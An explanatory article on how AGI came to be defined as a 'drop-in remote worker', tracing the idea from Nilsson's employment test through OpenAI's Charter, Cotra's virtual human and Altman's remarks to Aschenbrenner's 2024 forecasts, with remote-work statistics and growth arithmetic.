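# The "drop-in remote worker": how AGI came to be described as an AI colleague

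## What does it mean to describe AGI as a remote worker?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work or thought. Since 2024, many forecasters and AI companies have described it as a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that joins an organisation, learns its context as a new hire would, and does jobs at a computer without anyone having to rebuild the organisation around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast something close to this by the end of 2027 in *Situational Awareness*, an essay he published after leaving OpenAI.

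Describing AGI as a remote worker means imagining a computer program that a company could put to work as easily as a human assistant whom nobody there ever meets. Someone would give the program an email address and a password for the accounting system, share a folder of documents, and send a page of notes on how the office does things. The program would ask many questions by message in the first days and fewer later. It would send back finished work, such as a balanced ledger, a draft contract, or a reply to an angry customer, and the employer would judge it by that work because there would be little else to judge.

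Most of the AI that people used in the early 2020s fell short of a remote worker. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one small piece at a time. On its own it is awkward to use because it only continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, by training it further on people's ratings of its answers until it reliably replies to the person typing. A chatbot answers and then waits for the next message. Aschenbrenner compared the ChatGPT of 2024 to a human in an isolated box whom you can text. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to reach a goal. Asked to report on customers who pay late, an agent opens the ledger, finds the late payers, writes the report, checks its figures and files it. The same language model can be used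 in both a chatbot and an agent. The drop-in remote worker is an agent that does a whole job rather than a single task.

Definitions of AGI differ a good deal, and some don't mention jobs. For its October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, the news site Cybernews used AGI to mean a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, prefers a scorecard of separate abilities, including auditory processing and long-term memory. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% on it and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

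Transformative AI is different from AGI, though writers often treat them as the same. The term covers any AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its abilities. Some forecasts are about this kind of change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median member of one expert panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Someone could accept that forecast and still doubt that any machine will match people in every area. A company could also build AGI and keep it in a laboratory, where it would not transform the world.

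### One office job, three words

A clerk in the accounts office of a furniture wholesaler might match suppliers' invoices against orders, email the suppliers whose invoices are wrong, enter payments, and prepare the month's figures for the owner.

Forecasters who call the AI a worker make doing a job the standard, which is harder to meet than passing an exam. A bookkeeping exam question contains everything the candidate needs, but a clerk with an invoice for forty chairs and an order for thirty-eight has to find out who placed the order, recall that this supplier bills two deliveries together, write a civil email, and remember on Thursday that no reply has come. A program could get full marks in the exam and be useless at this work. Without "worker" in the phrase, the exam result might be enough to declare AGI.

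Some of the clerk's work is physical, such as walking over to the warehouse to count chairs when a delivery note looks wrong. The word "remote" excludes such duties from the standard, along with physical labour in general and anything else that requires a person in the room. Without it, no AI could qualify until a robot could count the chairs too, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. Matthew Barnett, writing in 2025 for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, thought robots able to clean an ordinary suburban house were still years away. Because of the exclusion, a system could meet the standard and still be unable to make a bed, so anyone who takes the "general" in AGI literally may not accept it as AGI.

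"Drop-in" means that the employer does not have to reorganise to use the worker. The wholesaler has long been able to shrink the clerk's job by pressing its suppliers to send invoices in one electronic format, buying software that matches them to orders, and rewriting its rules for approving payments. Much office automation has required firms to adapt in this way. A drop-in worker would read the badly scanned invoices and rambling emails that suppliers already send, and would use the accounting system the clerk uses now. Without the word "drop-in", the phrase would also cover software that could do the clerk's job only after consultants had spent two years adapting the firm to it. Aschenbrenner based a claim about the speed of economic change on this word, since a system that needs no reorganisation could spread much faster than one that does.

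### How much work is remote?

A remote job is one whose duties can all be done through a computer and a network connection. Economists began counting such jobs in earnest during the COVID-19 pandemic, for reasons unrelated to AI. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) gives the best-known estimate, that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. Because these jobs pay more on average than others, they account for 46% of all US wages.

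The two economists used a US government database that describes almost 1,000 occupations through surveys of the people who work in them. They drew up fifteen conditions, any one of which ruled an occupation out. For example, an occupation counted as impossible to do from home if the average respondent used email less than once a month, if most respondents worked outdoors every day, or if handling objects or dealing directly with the public was very important. Every computing occupation passed and no construction occupation did. For office and administrative work, which includes the wholesaler's clerk, the share that could be done from home was 65%, but only 51% when the economists went through the occupations by hand.

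Dingel and Neiman call the 37% an upper bound because they removed only the jobs that clearly could not be done at home and kept those that would merely be difficult to do there. For example, their method classes 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed reasonable in the spring of 2020, when so many schools were teaching online. Reclassifying teachers as unable to work from home would cut the national figure by about six percentage points.

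Barnett returned to the question with AI in mind. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task in the same database as remote or not, and it labeled 34% of them remote. That is close to the earlier figure, which counted jobs rather than tasks. Only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three. Barnett attributes the gap between these shares and the earlier figure to the pandemic, which he says temporarily lowered people's standards for what could be done adequately at a distance.

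Barnett's 13% is more relevant than the 37% to a milestone that consists of doing a job, and it is much less impressive. But Barnett's figure counts occupations, while Dingel and Neiman counted the people in them. A few office occupations that employ many people could raise the share of workers well above 13%.

Looser definitions of remote work give larger numbers. *In-Person, Hybrid or Remote?* (2024), a study of employers' views, cites a McKinsey survey from the spring of 2022 in which 58% of American job holders could work remotely at least part of the time. That definition is too loose here, because an AI that works only remotely could not do the parts of a job that must be done in person. Fewer people actually work from home. In figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 22.4% of people at work did some or all of their paid hours at home, and 10.5% did all of them there. Employers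 have become more willing to allow remote work, however. *Remote Work across Jobs, Companies, and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, revised January 2026) reports that the share of US job advertisements allowing at least one remote day a week more than tripled between 2019 and 2025.

### Automatable and automated

Just as some jobs could be done from home but aren't, some work is automatable, meaning that an existing AI system could do it, but not yet automated. Suppose a program goes on sale in January that can handle the wholesaler's invoices as well as the clerk can, for less money. The work is now automatable. The owner hears of the program in June, worries about who will answer the auditor's questions, and the following March lets it take over the invoices from half the suppliers. Half of the work is then automated, more than a year after all of it became automatable.

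Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about the earlier date, when AI becomes able to do the work. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Many of the striking numbers about AI and work also measure feasibility, not how many employers have handed tasks over to AI. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on AI's performance at text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, they put AI's success rate at roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 and above 70% by the autumn of 2025. If the trend holds, they expect AI to complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard with 88–97% success by 2030.

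It also doesn't show how many jobs an AI could do from end to end. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI could do only about 1% of US jobs entirely, without significant human oversight. For jobs that make up more than a quarter of US employment, it estimates that AI could do between 90% and 99% of the work. An economist might reasonably consider the second estimate more important, but an employer whose program does 95% of a clerk's job still needs a clerk, though perhaps one where there were several, and the remaining 5% is likely to include the difficult cases. Windfall Trust similarly distinguishes AI's performance on well-specified tasks from its performance in real workplaces, where much of the necessary knowledge is not written down.

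The economic stakes depend on automated work. Barnett tried to calculate what would happen to US output if AI took over remote work completely. He treats output, Y, as the joint product of remote labour, R, and in-person labour, N:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here A is the general level of technology and α is the share of remote work, which Barnett sets at 34%. The exponent ρ determines how easily one kind of labour can replace the other, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The result depends on σ. Barnett's pessimistic value is 0.5, which he borrows from the relation between food and other goods, since they are poor substitutes for each other. With that value ρ is −1, and as AI makes remote labour almost unlimited, the first term in the brackets approaches zero. In-person work then limits output to 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its old level. Barnett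 also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers find in-person jobs, which raises the limit to about 1.9 times, so output nearly doubles even in his pessimistic case. With an elasticity of 10, which he thinks is more realistic, output grows more than tenfold.

His evidence for the higher value is that US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers started working from home. He concedes that this may show only how many tasks were already remote. The tenfold figure should therefore be treated with caution, but the calculation explains why people who care about transformative AI are interested in ordinary office jobs.

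### Why forecasters want a milestone

If one forecaster says AGI will arrive in 2030 and another says 2060, they may disagree about the speed of progress. They may also expect the same events but define AGI differently. The first may count a program that can do a wholesaler's accounts, while the second requires one that can also run the warehouse. Until they agree on a definition, neither can learn anything from the other's date.

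AI researchers give very different forecasts depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is presumably a set of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't, though they point out that the second group had first considered particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the task milestone 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

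The gap has persisted. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates had moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI, under the definition they were given, already existed.

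Describing AGI as a remote worker is appealing because it ties the term to an event in working life that an employer might notice, though how precisely it does so is open to dispute. The description belongs with the occupation questions because it concerns whole jobs. But it leaves out jobs such as surgery and truck driving, and it adds a condition about reorganisation that neither group of researchers had to consider, so neither 2042 nor 2098 is a forecast of when the remote worker will arrive.

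## Who compared AGI to an employee before 2024?

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, proposed that researchers judge whether AI had reached the human level by the jobs it could do. He had directed work on Shakey, an early mobile robot, at the research institute SRI International. His *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) had set out the opposing views on whether machines that reason and perceive would cause unemployment.

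### Nilsson's employment test

The usual test of machine intelligence was one that Alan Turing, a British mathematician, proposed in 1950. A judge would exchange typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which was which. If judges could not reliably pick out the machine, it would deserve to be called intelligent.

Nilsson wanted to replace Turing's test with what he called the employment test, which he described in *AI Magazine* under the title "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the passage at length. To pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans." Researchers could then measure partial progress, which Turing's test doesn't do, by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably.

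Nilsson illustrated the test with 22 occupations from America's Job Bank, a government-backed listing of more than 1,500. The 22 include financial examiner, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. A person could plausibly do about eight of them from home. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and he replied, "After all, humans do all of those things."

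Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, compares Nilsson's approach with Turing's in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). On his reading, Turing's test is about imitating people, while Nilsson cared only whether a machine could do the useful things that people do. A program that chats charmingly and dodges hard questions might fool a judge for half an hour and still be unable to find out why the furniture wholesaler's invoice is wrong. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005), published in the same anniversary issue as Nilsson's article, reports complaints that Turing's test was too concerned with language and had too little to do with the physical world. Nilsson's list of jobs answers both complaints, whether or not he had them in mind.

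Nilsson also thought his field had lost sight of its goal. In *Routes to the Summit*, a talk abstract from around the same time, he compares human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain and describes climbers who have wandered off into green valleys to work on problems in biology, business and defence. In his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he presents the employment test alongside Turing's and then asks why so few people were working towards human-level AI.

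Nilsson's employment test might have encouraged specialized programs, since a firm could automate each job with a separate program and never build anything general. Nilsson recognized this risk and argued for general-purpose "educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. This part of his proposal most resembles a new employee, who arrives without knowing the job and learns it from colleagues and documents.

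Later in the article he relaxed the test. He thought many of the jobs on his list would probably disappear, as buggy-whip making had, and that it would be odd for a machine to fail because nobody wanted the work done any more. He therefore proposed counting automatable work, meaning jobs that people had the capability to automate, whether or not they had done so.

*What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought Nilsson's employment test to people who worried about the risks of AI. Luke Muehlhauser, its author, who ran MIRI at the time, listed four possible definitions of AGI in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty: passing Turing's test, making coffee in a house the robot has never seen, earning a university degree as a robot, and passing Nilsson's test. He leaned towards the last, and suggested making it usable by drawing up a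 fixed list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence.

Muehlhauser admitted that this was unfair in one way, because no single human could pass exams for a long list of jobs. He answered that many able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine that never sleeps or forgets might make up the time. A more serious weakness is that the exams would test the part of a job that is easiest to write down, while the wholesaler's clerk spends much of the day on work that is harder to describe.

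Muehlhauser also recalled how badly earlier researchers had chosen their milestones. Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Computers overtook the best players in the 1990s, and in 2013 Muehlhauser still thought AGI was several decades away. His second example was Google's driverless car. He might once have taken such a car as proof of AGI, but Google had built it using shortcuts, such as extremely precise maps of the roads. Engineers may also find ways to automate other jobs with much less intelligence than a person brings to them, as they did with chess. This is a good reason to prefer Nilsson's long list to any single occupation, and to take his term "educable" seriously.

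### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company needed a definition because some of its promises depended on one. For example, it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

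*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which argues against aiming at AGI, finds "key parallels" between OpenAI's definition and Nilsson's test. Both judge a machine by the work it can do. Nilsson required a machine to do the jobs humans do acceptably, while OpenAI requires it to outperform humans, but only at most of the valuable work. OpenAI also left out learning. The paper notes that OpenAI, unlike many others who have defined AGI, does not explicitly emphasise generality. Read literally, the Charter would allow a large collection of specialised programs to count as AGI, which Nilsson hoped to avoid.

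Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, restated the definition in *The OpenAI Mission* in 2019, on the day the company announced a new legal structure that would let it raise more capital. They wrote "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". They gave no reason for the change, and it may have been casual. But the new wording requires less independence, since a payroll program is automated and few people would call it highly autonomous.

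They compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company", not an employee, because companies already surpass what any individual can do and can cause great harm when nobody checks them. Their examples were logging companies that cut down rain forests and cigarette companies that get children to smoke. For the benefits, they imagined a network of computerised doctors that pools more clinical experience than any human doctor could acquire.

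OpenAI left a good deal undecided in both versions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) scores definitions of AGI by how well they could be used to settle a claim, and gives the Charter's definition only partial marks. The Charter's definition names a standard of comparison, a human worker in an occupation, but leaves open which occupations count, what quality of work is good enough, how much supervision is allowed, and what the work may cost or how long it may take. For example, a program might process invoices a hundred times faster than the clerk but make twice as many mistakes, or make fewer mistakes only because a manager checks every payment. In either case, it isn't obvious whether the program outperforms the clerk.

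*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that OpenAI also did not explain "most". Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs that can be done remotely make up less than half of US employment and earn less than half of US wages. If physical work counts, an AI could outperform people at every remote job and still not meet OpenAI's definition. If physical work doesn't count, it could meet the definition by outperforming people at slightly more than half of remote work. A company could therefore announce AGI many years earlier under the second reading.

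*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, argues that these definitions involve choices about values as much as about measurement. It objects that a standard of economically valuable work treats other kinds of work as less valuable. The Charter's standard would presumably miss the work of a person who looks after an elderly parent without pay. The paper similarly argues that anyone who leaves physical tasks out of the definition has decided that those tasks matter less.

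The best defence of the Charter is that most people care about AGI because of its effect on their livelihoods, so a definition based on work measures what matters to them. That is a reasonable argument for judging AI by work, but it doesn't supply the details missing from the definition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called the question of what an AGI must be able to do "murky", so he picked two specific applications and discussed what research each would need. His approach was clearer but did not claim to cover work in general.

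### Cotra's virtual human

The idea of a specifically remote worker appears in the work of Ajeya Cotra, who was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that gives grants for work on the risks of AI. In 2020 she circulated a draft report, "Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors", which estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative AI. She explained her reasoning in a May 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk.

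Cotra would call AI transformative if it made the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She and her colleagues preferred this definition to talking about AGI because it avoided arguments about whether a machine could have feelings or fall in love. Filan thought its drawback was that it described only the technology's effects and gave no idea of what the technology was, and Cotra agreed that it lacked concreteness.

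This was a practical problem for her, because she wanted to estimate the cost of training the machine and could not do that from its effect alone. So she imagined something specific, a "virtual human" that could handle the same variety of remote tasks as a human employee, at a similar quality, cost and speed.

Because the AI she had in mind was modeled on a human, Cotra could start from the brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated the brain's computing power, with a central figure of about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. He reasoned that each of the brain's connections fires about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to between one and ten operations. Cotra divided this figure by ten because a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does. She then multiplied it by about 100 because engineers usually build less efficient things than evolution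 does; cameras, for example, were still less efficient than eyes. The result was a model with about ten times the brain's computing power. She used several methods to estimate the computation needed to train it, and asked when somebody would be able to pay for it.

Her estimates of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The virtual human gave her a way to estimate a date, but the estimate was imprecise, and she told Filan that people should still be very uncertain about the timing after reading the report.

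Cotra held that a virtual human would be sufficient for transformative AI but not necessary. Developers could run a great many copies of it, and she believed that so many cheap, competent remote workers would speed up the economy enough to meet her definition. But an AI that was far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others might also transform the economy, as might several specialised systems together. She still thought that a model much less capable than a human in many respects would not be enough. She called a virtual human "a really particular target" and didn't expect anyone to hit it exactly.

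The safer-sounding half of her claim, that a virtual human would be enough, is open to question. In Barnett's pessimistic case, the shortage of in-person labour stops growth once output has roughly doubled. That would be an enormous change, but the economy would not keep doubling every two and a half years. For growth to continue, the virtual humans would have to relieve the shortage of physical labour, most obviously by inventing better robots.

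In a series of essays in 2021, Holden Karnofsky, one of the founders of Open Philanthropy, described an AI system that could automate the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He thought such a system would be enough to make this the most important century in history, even if it was narrower than AGI and came nowhere close to passing Nilsson's test. It might be useless as a paralegal or a receptionist and still change the world through its discoveries, including how to build better versions of itself.

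Cotra's account is therefore closer to the drop-in remote worker than Karnofsky's is. She also considered cost, which Nilsson and OpenAI had left out of their definitions. AI Impacts notes in its reference pages that people sometimes use "human-level AI" for a system that can match a person at any price, and sometimes for one that is as cheap as a person and can be used in the same situations. A program that did the clerk's work for a million dollars a month would be human-level in the first sense, but the wholesaler would have no reason to hire it.

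### Altman's co-worker

By 2022 the comparison with an employee had become explicit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described AGI as the equivalent of a median human you could hire as a co-worker, who could do anything you would be happy to have a remote co-worker do behind a computer. Press reports differ on which interview the remark comes from. The most likely source is his conversation with Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, at a summit the firm held in August 2022. Greylock broadcast the recording again after OpenAI released ChatGPT some months later, according to Chartable's *AI for the next era*.

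In the transcript of the conversation, Hoffman's *AI for the Next Era*, Altman also praises early work on agents that use computers and follow instructions in ordinary language. He expects new companies to tune large general models for single purposes, such as medicine. A specialised medical model would be a useful product, but an employer could not move it from one kind of work to another, as they could with the co-worker Altman describes.

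Altman's description is much easier to picture than the Charter's because it involves a hiring decision, which employers know how to make, and excludes physical work. It also seems to lower the standard, since the Charter requires systems that outperform humans and a median human outperforms only half of them. How much lower depends on what "median human" means. The median bookkeeper has years of practice, while the median adult would do the wholesaler's accounts badly. An AI that matched the median worker in every remote occupation would be far more capable than any individual person. An AI that matched the median adult at each task might not be worth employing unless it could also learn the work as a new recruit does.

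The phrase "median human" drew criticism in September 2023, after *New York* magazine quoted it in a profile of Altman. Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of technology at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the news site Insider that comparing AI with median or average humans was somewhat offensive, and he thought the idea was vague. A kinder word could address the offence, but the vagueness is harder to fix. "Median human" doesn't specify a population, an occupation or a measure of performance, so two people could agree with Altman's definition and still disagree about whether a particular system met it.

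Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed another replacement for Turing's test that summer. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make 1 million* (2023), he argued that machines had almost passed the old test, and arguably already had, so researchers could no longer learn much from it. His new test was whether an AI could go out and make $1 million. Nilsson had also turned away from conversation as a test, but at a time when machines were still bad at it. A sum of money is easier to check than performance in a job, but an AI might make $1 million through one clever trade or one fraud without showing that it could do an ordinary week's work.

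### Who influenced whom?

In November 2023, some forecasters were giving dates for when AI would be able to do nearly all remote jobs. So when Aschenbrenner wrote about the drop-in remote worker in June 2024, the main parts of the idea were already in print. Nilsson had proposed jobs as the standard for AI, and a machine that could learn them. Cotra had limited the work to what people can do remotely and required AI to do it at a competitive price. Altman had described AGI as a colleague a company would hire.

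There is little evidence that these people borrowed from one another. OpenAI cites nobody in its Charter, and the resemblance to Nilsson's test shows only that OpenAI and Nilsson found the same standard attractive. There is better evidence that some of them knew each other's work. Cotra and Karnofsky were colleagues, and her report cites his 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Muehlhauser thanked Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI and economic growth, for comments on the 2013 post that favoured Nilsson's test. Aschenbrenner's acknowledgements name Shulman, Karnofsky and Sutskever, with whom he had worked at OpenAI.

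These acknowledgements show that Aschenbrenner had contact with the people he thanked, but not that he took the remote worker from any of them. He could have got the idea from Altman, whose company he worked for, or from the forecasters of 2023, or he could have arrived at it alone. The pandemic may also have contributed. Nilsson's 2005 list includes dishwashers and roofers' helpers, and OpenAI didn't mention remote work in 2018. Cotra and Altman both described remote workers after 2020, when millions of people had discovered that they could do their jobs without meeting their colleagues. Progress in AI was also coming mainly from software that handled text, which would have led them to think of remote work too.

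The phrase "drop-in remote worker" appears in none of these definitions. Cotra came near it when she told Filan that a transformative model would double the economy within a couple of years "if you dropped it into the world today", but she was describing the size of the effect and did not say whether firms would have to reorganise to use the model. AI Impacts came nearer in substance, describing a system as cheap as a person and usable in the same situations. Someone may well have used the phrase earlier, in a blog post or in conversation, but Aschenbrenner made it prominent and gave the word "drop-in" a role in his argument that it did not have in the earlier accounts.

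## What did "Situational Awareness" argue in June 2024?

Leopold Aschenbrenner was about 22 when he published *Situational Awareness*. He entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at the top of his class in 2021, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 essay in The New Atlantis about his forecast. At OpenAI he worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, he had asked outside experts for comments on a safety research document, and the company considered this a leak.

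He had also researched economic growth, and by the time the essay spread he was running an investment firm focused on AGI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) names the firm's main early backers as Patrick Collison, John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He therefore had a financial stake in the future he was predicting, which is a reason to check his arithmetic but not to dismiss it.

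The 165-page essay came out in early June 2024. It covers AGI, the far more capable systems Aschenbrenner expected to follow, the cost of data centres, theft of AI secrets, rivalry with China, and a government project that he thought would take over AI development. The drop-in remote worker comes from the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which contains the forecast for 2027.

### Counting orders of magnitude

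Aschenbrenner estimated how much the inputs to AI had grown between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and its GPT-4 in 2023. He then asked how much more they would grow by the end of 2027. He measured growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, so a thousandfold increase is three OOMs.

Aschenbrenner counts what he calls effective compute, which combines the arithmetic used to train a model with the efficiency of the training method. If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the arithmetic, effective compute rises by one order of magnitude (OOM) without any new chips.

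Aschenbrenner used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which are about 4 × 10^21 operations for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. He puts the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, though Epoch's lowest figure for GPT-4 would make it 2,000 times. He estimates from public information that better algorithms added another one to two orders of magnitude, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

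| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs "very likely", 3 "plausible" |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Other changes | From raw language model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

His best guess of five OOMs is a little generous. The two OOMs of computing power that he thought very likely and the two he expected from algorithms make four, or a tenth of the growth he estimated. To reach five, he needs the larger computing cluster, costing over $100 billion, which he called only plausible. His trend rates, half an OOM a year each for computing power and algorithms, also give four OOMs over four years. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027, so the trend alone would come close to five.

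To show the scale, he supposed that OpenAI took three months to train GPT-4. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so a lab with 100,000 times the effective compute could train an equivalent model in about a minute.

Aschenbrenner then moved from inputs to abilities. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, because it could barely count to five, and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, because it beat most high-school students on their exams. If 4.5 to 6 OOMs took AI from preschool to the end of high school, he reasoned, about five more might take it to the level of people with doctorates and experts. He admitted that comparing AI with human intelligence was "difficult and flawed". His argument relies heavily on that comparison, however, and while effective compute is measured in arithmetic, nobody has a unit for the difference in ability between a preschooler and a high-school student, or a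 reason to think that the next step in ability is the same size.

### What was holding the chatbot back

Aschenbrenner argued that more effective compute alone would give only a cleverer chatbot. He thought obstacles kept models from using abilities they already had, and he called removing these obstacles "unhobbling". In his simplest example, a person who had to answer a hard sum with the first number that came to mind would do badly, but would do much better with a pencil and paper. Language models also answered immediately until researchers began prompting them to write out their steps. He estimated that this small change improved performance on mathematical problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would.

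He had better evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On METR's agent tasks, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released, after further training, succeeded 20% of the time. More training, tools and surrounding software raised the figure to nearly 40%. All three results came from the same underlying model. An Epoch AI survey of similar techniques found that they were typically equivalent to a five- to thirtyfold increase in effective compute.

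Aschenbrenner argued that the models of 2024 were still hobbled because they had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer, mostly answered without working through the problem first, and had no information about the company using them. He then identified three improvements that together would turn a chatbot into a co-worker.

He called one of them solving the "onboarding problem". Onboarding gives a new worker the documents, access and working knowledge that a job needs. Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 was clever enough to do a good part of many people's jobs, but compared it to a bright recruit who had arrived five minutes ago and hadn't read the company's documents or old messages or spoken to anyone on the team. After a month, the same person is useful. He suggested that developers could onboard a model by letting it read a great deal of material at once. The context, or amount of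 text a model can take into account while answering, had grown from about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google had given Gemini a dictionary and a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and it had learned to translate into the language about as well as a person using the same books.

The Kalamang result is impressive, but it relied on a grammar that somebody had already written. Much of what the furniture wholesaler's clerk knows, such as which supplier bills two deliveries together, is not written down. A long context would help with this only if the model could also ask about it and remember the answer next month.

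Another improvement was to let models work for longer. The last was to let them use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, so they could join video calls, send emails, read shared documents and use the company's software. He thought this was the most straightforward of the three.

Aschenbrenner expected the result to be "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". He defined this as an agent that "joins your company" and "is onboarded like a new human hire". It would message colleagues, use the company's software and submit changes to its code. Given a large project, it would do the equivalent of "a human going away for weeks to independently complete the project". He thought this would probably require a somewhat better model than GPT-4, but possibly not a much better one.

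Aschenbrenner's definition, unlike Altman's description of a remote co-worker, requires the system to arrive as a new employee does and to work unsupervised for weeks. His only early example was Devin, an AI agent for writing software, and he said he did not know how well it worked in practice.

### How many tokens are in a week's work?

Aschenbrenner converted tokens into human time to show how much longer models would have to work. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week. That is 6,000 tokens an hour and 240,000 a week, so a million tokens equals 167 hours of work, or a little over four workweeks.

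His own table gives only rough amounts, each row ten times the previous one. The last column below applies his assumptions to the smallest and largest numbers each row could mean.

| Tokens | Aschenbrenner's human equivalent | Range under his assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 1 to 10 minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 1 hour 40 minutes to about 2 workdays |
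| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | About 2 workdays to 4 weeks |
| Millions | Multiple months | 4 weeks to about 42 weeks |

Every label falls within its range, so the table is sound as a rough guide, but it is less reliable for any particular number. One million tokens is about one month of work, and "multiple months" needs two million or more. A hundred thousand tokens is about two days, although its row is labelled a workweek. The New Atlantis made the same conversion for OpenAI's o1, which could write up to 100,000 tokens in one answer, and also got two workdays.

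Aschenbrenner put the ChatGPT of 2024 in the top row. He thought it could use only hundreds of tokens before it went off course or got stuck, so reaching the bottom row would take four orders of magnitude more tokens. He called this gap an overhang, meaning that the gains were already available to anyone who learned how to get them.

Aschenbrenner based his estimate of the benefit on a 2021 study by Jones of programs that play the board game Hex. It found that a small program could match a larger one if it had more time to think about each move, with around 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking making up for one OOM of training. At that rate, four OOMs of thinking would be worth about 3.3 OOMs of training, which Aschenbrenner rounded to three, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He said this would follow if language models behaved like the Hex programs. But Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner,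 so a program that thinks for longer can tell whether it is making progress, while a clerk who has spent a week on a dispute with a supplier often can't.

Aschenbrenner based the figure of 100 tokens a minute on the speed of a person's inner monologue and called it a rough estimate. If people think at 300 tokens a minute, a million tokens is only about a week and a half of work. A bigger problem is that tokens measure how much a model writes, so a month's worth of tokens may not produce a month's worth of work.

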